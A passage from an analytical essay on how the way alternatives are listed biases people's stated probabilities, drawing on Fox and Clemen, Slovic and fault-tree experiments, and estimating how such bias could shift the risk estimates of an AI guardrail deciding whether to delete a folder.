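Ding and Feldman's replication had 603 American participants, many more than any of the originals. It found the effect again, though weaker, for most of the probability judgements, including the one about the job applicant. It found no consistent support for the effect in one of the weather-style questions or in the choice between options. So there is good evidence that a list changes the probabilities people state, which are what a guardrail acts on, but much less evidence that it changes what people then do.

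Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, studied a procedure common among risk analysts, in which an expert assigns a probability to each event on a list. The answers were biased towards equal probabilities for whatever events the analyst had listed. Fox and Clemen attribute this to people starting from equal probabilities and adjusting too little for what they know.

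A small bias of this kind can overwhelm a small probability. Suppose an expert's knowledge supports a 0.001 probability of harm, but a tenth of her answer comes from the equal share. If the list contains only "harm" and "no harm", she reports

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509

If the analyst divides "no harm" into nine cases, the equal share is 0.1 and she reports 0.0109. Neither answer closely reflects the 0.001 she had reason to believe. With a harm limit of 0.05, a guardrail using her answers would reject the action with the short list and allow it with the long one.

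Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how many Americans die each year from 41 different causes. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and they judged accidents to kill as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. A pull towards equal shares would produce this pattern, but so could newspaper coverage, which people's errors followed closely. With the true death rates held constant, the correlation between the judged number of deaths and the number reported was 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for another. The experiments on wording and fault trees are better evidence about the effect of the list because they changed the list and kept the topic the same.

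### The same test for a language model

If a language model supplies the priors for a guardrail, a designer could test the model in the same way. She could ask it for the probability that nothing uses the folder when the only alternative is "something uses it", then ask again in a separate conversation where the alternatives are ten named programs and "something else". The probability that nothing uses the folder should be the same both times. Like the fault-tree experimenters, she could then remove five of the programs and check whether the probability of "something else" rises by the amount those five had.

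The test would be particularly relevant to Self-Assessment, the multiple-choice method of weighting groups of explanations, because the number of options could influence the answers. Language models may have a similar bias because they learn from text that people wrote, but the experiments on people don't establish whether a particular model has it or how large it is. A result for one model also may not hold for its successor.

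### From these measurements to a guardrail

We can compare these cases with the folder by converting each change in probability into the factor by which the odds change. This factor is the phantom evidence that comes from changing the list or its weights.

| Case | Closest change | Probabilities | Factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model of sequence learning | Extra entries with their own weight | 0.05 and 0.01 | about 5 |
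| A country's area as an influence on growth | Near-copies made to share weight | 0.14 and 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Unlisted causes of car trouble | Refinement in reverse | 0.47 and 0.16 | 4.8 |
| Job applicant | Alternatives divided and given extra weight | 0.40 and 0.23 | 2.2 |

(The country's area is the variable whose odds changed most in the growth regressions when the random-data prior replaced equal weights.)

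Only a shift by a factor of about 9 or more would bring the estimated risk of deleting the folder under a harm limit of 0.05, so none of these shifts would be enough, but they would matter for closer decisions. With the folder's two probabilities of harm, a factor of 5 against the dangerous hypothesis would wrongly allow any action whose average risk should have been between 0.05 and about 0.18, and a factor of 2 would allow those between 0.05 and 0.09.

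The effect could be larger than these factors. The psychological experiments used short lists, and their participants partly corrected for how the list was written. A program that weights each entry equally makes no such correction, and its list may have thousands of entries. Experiments can measure how often real lists are uneven and by how much. The effect seems modest in the growth regressions, but economists chose those 49 variables by hand, and an automated generator could produce a much more repetitive list.

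None of the four cases in the table concerns a rare catastrophe, so the researchers could usually check which estimate was better. FitzGerald and colleagues used participants they had left out, and a garage's repair records would show how often the ignition is to blame. Even dams fail often enough for their failures to be counted. About one in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, according to Slovic and colleagues, although engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure for a new dam.

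Nuclear power is closer to the guardrail problem. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability that a reactor core would melt, but the record of such accidents was too short to check the estimate. An official review three years later concluded that the study had certainly understated its margins of error, though the reviewers could not say by how much.
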